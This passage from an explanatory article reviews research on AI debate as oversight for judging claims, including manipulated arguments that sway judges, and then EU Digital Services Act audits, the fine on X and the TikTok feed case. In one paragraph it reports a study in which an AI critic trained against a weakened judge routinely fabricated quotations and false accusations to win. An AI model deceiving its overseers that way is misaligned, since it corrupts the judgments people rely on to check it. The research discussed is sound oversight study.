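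A larger experiment casts doubt on AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific topics in front of AI judges and a total of 507 people across several set-ups. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. When instructed to adopt a persona with a false belief about the topic, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13% accuracy before the debate to 8% after it.

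Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser brought no improvement. The gain is less impressive than it looks because the group started below 50%, with about half of the judges chosen for their false beliefs. Guessing at random after the debate would have raised their accuracy to 50%, which is more than half of the gain. Combining several judges' verdicts by vote raised final accuracy to 62.5%, or 65.3% when confident judges' votes counted for more. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

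### Persuasive falsehoods and arguments too long to check

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain fallacies or exploit first impressions. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of judges could tell which side had been rewritten.

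The effect of ordinary rhetoric may be smaller, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge. They also never gave both sides the same tricks. Two debaters trained to win would probably both learn them, and the effects might partly cancel out.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order could explain the gap, which would be a serious flaw in debate, but so could differences between the stories. There were only four stories, the same side always went first in each, and the two in which the truthful side spoke second may have been harder. Showing every debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, would separate the two explanations.

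A more basic threat is that debaters can invent evidence. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an AI critic trained with a deliberately weakened AI judge. The critic routinely made up quotations or falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the question, rather than criticising its opponent's mathematics, and it easily swayed the judge. In a debate about a post, software could at least check that each quotation appears in the cited source.

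Honest debaters can also lose because an argument is too long. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three at a time. Each step may look sound while the judge loses track of the whole argument. The honest debater may struggle too, because the original theory allowed it an exponential number of steps, far more than any real system could carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which an honest debater needs far fewer steps, even against a liar with exponentially more computation. This result is mathematical, and people might still fail to follow the debate.

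### Judges who can look things up

In many of the most encouraging experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Rahman and colleagues cite one in which human judges reached up to 88% accuracy on reading comprehension questions. Debate helps less when the judge can see the text, so part of its benefit comes from finding evidence, which a search engine can also do.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked raters who could search the web to check sentences written by Gemini. They focused on the 280 sentences about which their AI fact-checker was least confident. Raters working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them two opposing AI assessments, a debate with one turn each, did not improve accuracy. Showing them only the AI's search results and selected quotations raised it to 73.3%.

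The debate didn't mislead raters when the AI's own verdict was wrong or help them when it was right, so they may have ignored it. This result is weaker evidence against longer debates, in which judges can ask questions. But for ordinary fact-checking, it suggests starting with good evidence before adding arguments.

An AI-written critique is a simpler alternative to debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI answered programming and logic problems, a critic assessed each answer, and a weaker AI judge decided whether it was correct. Debate helped in only three of five pairs of models. In those three, a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and adding rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts. The critic in those pairs was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just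 accepting it.

Elasky and colleagues did not test factual claims. The nearest evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, who also showed raters a single AI assessment with its reasoning and verdict. These raters were right on 86% of the sentences the AI judged correctly but did worse than unaided raters on those it got wrong, with no significant gain overall. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people AI answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but did not significantly raise it when the AI was wrong.

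### How debate could work at scale

Debate can make people's verdicts better informed, but a person still has to judge each of the millions of debates that AI systems can produce. Sessions in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes. At that pace, Meta's reviewers could judge at most about one in 5,000 of the posts on Facebook and Instagram.

AI debate could improve the human checks that auditors make on a random sample, but the judges' accuracy measured so far is too low for this. If 10% of posts were false and judges were right 70% of the time about true and false posts alike, they would label 34% of posts false, and any estimate corrected with their verdicts would have the same error. Auditors would need to show judges the sources, combine several verdicts on each claim, and test the judges on claims with well-established answers.

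Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. When people decided the 280 sentences it was least certain about, by majority vote and with the AI's evidence to help them, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. The gain may be slightly smaller elsewhere, because the researchers chose the cut-off for uncertainty partly because it worked well on these same sentences. Once raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

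Sending 15% of Meta's decisions to people would still mean reviewing at least 30 billion posts a quarter. To reduce the need for human judges, Irving and colleagues proposed training AI judges to predict human verdicts, and testing them by showing the same debates to people. They intended debate mainly as a training method. If debating taught an AI to answer honestly, it could later answer without debating each time, but auditors would have to check by other means that it was still honest.

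## Audits required by European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires each company to examine the risks of its own service, and auditors, researchers and regulators then check its work. The law does not require anyone to review a platform's billions of individual decisions. The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Google Search, Bing, Facebook, TikTok and X. Four of the DSA's articles matter most for ranking and misinformation.

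| Article | Who has to act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | The company | Assess the risks that its service creates for society, at least once a year |
| 35 | The company | Take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks |
| 37 | An independent auditor | Check at least once a year whether the company has met its duties |
| 40 | The company | Give qualified researchers access to data |

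The Act covers misinformation mainly through Article 34, whose list of risks includes negative effects on civic discourse and elections (Quaritsch, 2026, *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?*). It does not ban false statements in general, so a platform does not breach it just because a user posts something false about a polling station. But the platform could break the law by ignoring the risk that its feed will spread such posts widely before an election.

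A code of conduct on disinformation adds more specific commitments for companies that sign it. Since July 2025, independent auditors have had to check each year whether signatories keep these commitments, and the code has served as a benchmark for Article 35, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports*.

### How an audit works

The company chooses its auditor and pays for the audit. Google, for example, picked the accounting firm EY again for its second annual audit, which covered June 2024 to May 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the audit procedure and includes rules meant to limit this conflict of interest. An auditor should not advise the company on compliance, moderate its content or test its moderation software, but a firm that audits the company's accounts is eligible.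 The auditor must attach its contract with the company to the report.

Before the audit starts, the company must give the auditor its measurements, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and a description of its internal controls. It must also provide access to data, algorithms, test environments, staff and premises. The outside researchers described so far had far less access.

The auditor then estimates the audit risk, which is the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion. Suppose a platform updates its ranking model every week. A faulty update is fairly likely (inherent risk), the company's monitoring may not catch it (control risk), and the auditor may run its tests in a week when the model works well (detection risk). The higher these risks, the more evidence the auditor needs.

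For ranking systems, that evidence can include interviews with engineers, logs, and analysis of how several algorithms interact. The auditor can also recalculate the company's accuracy figures, experiment in a simulated environment, or test the live system, for instance by scraping it or trying to trick it. Artificial accounts like those used in the outside tests of X would fit these rules.

The auditor must always test the company's internal controls and analyse evidence of compliance, but must test the ranking system itself only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers a test necessary. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose but are not binding, recommend testing algorithmic systems more generally. In principle, an auditor who has no doubts and sees no need for a test could approve a feed without testing what it shows people.

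For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with a poor complaints form gets the same overall opinion as one with a feed full of false medical advice. If the auditor can't reach a conclusion, it has to explain why.

Each conclusion needs a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. This level is a matter of professional judgement and doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, such as the 95% often used for confidence intervals.

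### How the benchmark affects the result

Suppose a search engine's benchmark is that fewer than 2% of its top results for health queries promote a false claim. The auditor has experts check 400 randomly chosen results, and they find that 12 (3%) promote a false claim. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3% to 4.7%, so the engine may or may not have met its benchmark. If the auditor had checked 1,600 results and found 48 that promoted false claims, the interval would be 2.2% to 3.8%, and the engine would clearly have missed its benchmark. Auditors choose the sample size without interference from the company and must justify it in the report.

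If the company had set its benchmark at 5%, the same 48 bad results would have met it easily. Auditors base their criteria on the company's own benchmarks, so a company can improve its chances of being found compliant by setting a less demanding benchmark. An auditor who finds the company compliant but the benchmark too lax adds a remark, which makes the conclusion "positive with comments".

Auditors have some room to object. They must also assess whether the company's measures are effective, partly by comparing the risk before and after the company introduced them. Such comparisons can mislead because, for example, false claims about voting will become less common after an election whatever the platform does.

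A sample large enough for the whole EU can also be small for any one language. Dividing 1,600 results evenly among the EU's 24 official languages leaves about 67 for each. That would be enough to notice a gap as large as the one between Google's German and Russian results about the supposed Ukrainian laboratories, but not to distinguish a rate of 3% from one of 6%.

### What the published audits cover

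These audits usually start from the company's own account of its compliance. For Deloitte's *Independent Accountant's Report* (2024) on Bing, Microsoft asserted in writing that Bing complied with its obligations, and Deloitte then examined that assertion. EY's *2024 Google Ireland Limited DSA Audit Report* (2024), on YouTube, also starts with a compliance report by the company's management.

Financial audits work in much the same way. A company draws up its accounts, and an auditor checks them. This format suits duties such as publishing a report on time, but it suits misinformation less well. The DSA does not require a company to publish how common false claims are, so the auditor may have no such figure to check.

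KPMG, which audits TikTok, compared the audits for 2024/25 and found that duties on content moderation drew the most negative opinions. The main problems were with procedures for handling users' complaints, dealing with people who misuse the service, and working with "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports a platform must treat as a priority. The European Commission's requests for information, by contrast, concentrated on risk assessment and mitigation, followed by recommender systems.

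In the reports published in late 2026, many auditors declined to judge the same areas that regulators were investigating. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) gives the example of TikTok, where KPMG reached no conclusion on measures to protect minors, transparency duties or tools for reporting illegal content. Deloitte excluded seven risks from its audit of the online shop Shein, including some related to how Shein explains its recommender system and lets users change it.

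The auditors waited for the Commission's findings because regulators had more detailed information than they did. This is a fair reason for caution, but it leaves the audits weakest where there is most cause for suspicion. The Commission had intended audits to inform its supervision, which they can't do if auditors wait for its findings.

Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports also do not establish whether users are safe. TikTok reported that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. This figure does not show how many AI-generated videos TikTok missed or how many people watched the ones it labelled, and a count of removed posts has the same gaps.

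The figures on exposure in Meta's report came from outside the company. The Spanish fact-checker Maldita found that almost 60 fraudulent pages had bought more than 570 advertisements in early 2025, which drew nearly a million views. Almost half the advertisements ran for four hours or less, which helped them avoid detection. The figures cover only the advertisements Maldita found, so the total may be much higher.

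Comparing one year with the next is also getting harder. Meta merged its reports on Facebook and Instagram, cutting the number of pages by 45%, and changed how it ranks risks. TikTok and Bing also changed their methods. If a risk has a lower rating than last year, readers can't easily tell whether the risk fell or the scale changed.

### The fine on X

The Commission can also investigate companies itself. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for deceptive verification marks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers, according to the press release in EU Reporter's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The fine was the Commission's first on a very large platform under the Act, and it did not concern misinformation as such.

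The Commission did not publish the 183-page decision, but Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee did. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the evidence in the decision. The Commission relied on independent studies, expert interviews, its own trials of the site and X's answers to its questions.

X sold "verified" status to anyone who paid, and its reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application. Users had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page to find out what the verification mark meant. The case also involved ranking, because X showed paying subscribers' replies more prominently.

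Users could not search X's archive of advertisements by content. They had to choose one country, one advertiser and a date range, then wait three minutes and 20 seconds for the report, even if it was empty. X's software caused the delay by running 100 checks of two seconds each.

A French research institute also found that only 58% of the advertisements X had shown to a sample of French users were in the archive. The rest were probably missing because X or the advertiser had deleted the account or the post. Accounts that X suspends may be more likely than others to have run misleading advertisements, so an auditor who searched the archive for such advertisements could badly undercount them.

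### Researchers' requests for data

X approved no researchers' applications for data before 26 January 2024, and by May 2024 it had rejected 95.8% of applications. It rejected some applicants only because they were based outside the EU, although they were studying risks within it. Successful applicants could download a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of what Twitter's old academic programme had allowed. X's terms also banned scraping, although the Commission considered scraping necessary for research on how X recommends posts.

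These requests were for public data. Rules that took effect in October 2025 let researchers request data that platforms don't publish. A national regulator vets the researchers and their project, then sends the request to the platform. Such data could include the view logs that Science Feedback's researchers lacked.

It is still unclear how many requests under the new rules have succeeded. The requests depend on national regulators, and several countries, including Poland, the Czech Republic and France, were slow to give their regulators the necessary powers, according to *The EU's Online Safety Moonshot Is Losing Altitude* (Scott, 2026).

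Public data also remains hard to get. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were not giving researchers adequate access (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to Quaritsch, in February 2026 X was still refusing data to researchers who wanted to observe elections, despite the fine and several defeats in court.

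The Commission's pressure has worked better on simpler matters. In November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's promise to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and to let them explain their appeals and attach evidence. Punto Informatico's *DSA* reports that Meta still faces cases over disinformation, the visibility of political content and the lack of a tool for monitoring posts in real time. Meta closed its earlier tool, CrowdTangle, in August 2024.

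### The case against TikTok's feed

A breach is harder to prove for TikTok's "For You" feed than for a slow archive, because the Commission has to show that the ranking itself creates a risk. On 6 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the feed's "rabbit hole effect". According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends. This can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The finding doesn't depend on whether any of the videos are false.

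The Commission's short notice doesn't describe its evidence. The Commission gave more detail about a separate preliminary finding in February 2026, which concerned TikTok features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Investigators used TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, its answers to their questions, scientific research and interviews with experts, according to *La Comisión considera preliminarmente que el diseño adictivo de TikTok infringe*, a Spanish translation of the Commission's announcement.

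The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* gives more of the reasoning behind the November finding. The Commission believes that TikTok's efforts to vary the feed don't sufficiently reduce how often people see similar videos, and that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to the "not interested" button. Someone who presses the button but lingers on the next sad video may therefore keep getting more of them. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users explicitly ask for and test the algorithm regularly.

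An outside auditor could test the claim about the button using pairs of artificial accounts. Both accounts in a pair would watch the same videos for the same time, but only one would press "not interested". The auditor could then compare what the feed showed them. This would measure the button's effect on what the feed shows, but not the feed's effect on anyone's mental health.

*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok had named some of these problems in its own risk assessments. These yearly reports were therefore of some use, even though the Commission found their analysis inadequate. TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The company can still respond before any final decision. If it loses, the fine could reach 6%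 of its worldwide annual turnover.

Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the finding also matters for other large platforms with similar feeds. Similar reasoning might one day apply to misinformation, since a feed that responds to viewing time could also keep showing false medical advice to someone who watches it. The Commission would then also have to establish which videos were false.

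### Too weak, or a threat to free speech?

Some critics think the system depends too much on what companies choose to disclose. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three yearly reports had assessed Grok as a risk. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to undress people in photographs, and it generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Because the reports leave out Grok, they also don't cover the verdicts it gives when people ask whether a post is true.

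Quaritsch examined recent elections in Romania, Germany and Poland and found that platforms claimed to have effective measures against most risks, while outside observers often reported failures. In Poland, TikTok videos alleging election fraud drew millions of views. It is unclear whether this broke the law, because neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines define how effective a platform's measures have to be.

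Some auditors have contradicted the companies that pay them, although it is reasonable to worry that auditors will be lenient. FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's argument against site-wide age checks and found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The online marketplace AliExpress rated its fraud risk "very low", but FTI found that it had not shown that its measures against illegal and suspected counterfeit goods were effective enough. Neither case required the auditor to judge a ranking system's effect on misinformation, where a lenient conclusion would be easier to defend.

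By contrast, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress call the Act an illegitimate attack on Americans' freedom of speech, according to Scott, and want to use a review expected in 2027 to weaken it. Chan (2025) reported in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* that the fine risked reviving this dispute.

The complaint deserves to be taken seriously because if a company could face a large fine for missing false posts, and nobody can tell it how many it may miss, its safest course is to flag more. In the earlier example of a million posts, moving from the middle threshold to the low one caught 350 more false posts but flagged 59,700 more acceptable ones. Many of those would be lawful speech, which a company could suppress without any official ordering it to.

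The Act contains some protection against censorship. Auditors must consider fundamental rights when they assess a company's measures, and users can challenge moderation decisions. The two main cases so far also offer little support for the charge of censorship. The Commission fined X for misleading users and withholding information, and the changes it wants at TikTok concern how the feed uses people's behaviour, not which opinions it may show.

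The Commission's open case on information manipulation on X, which covers whether Community Notes are effective enough, will be a better test of the objection. X may have to do more about posts that are false but legal if the Commission decides that the notes are inadequate. A decision that they are adequate would give other platforms a reason to replace fact-checkers with notes, even though most notes on X are never shown publicly.
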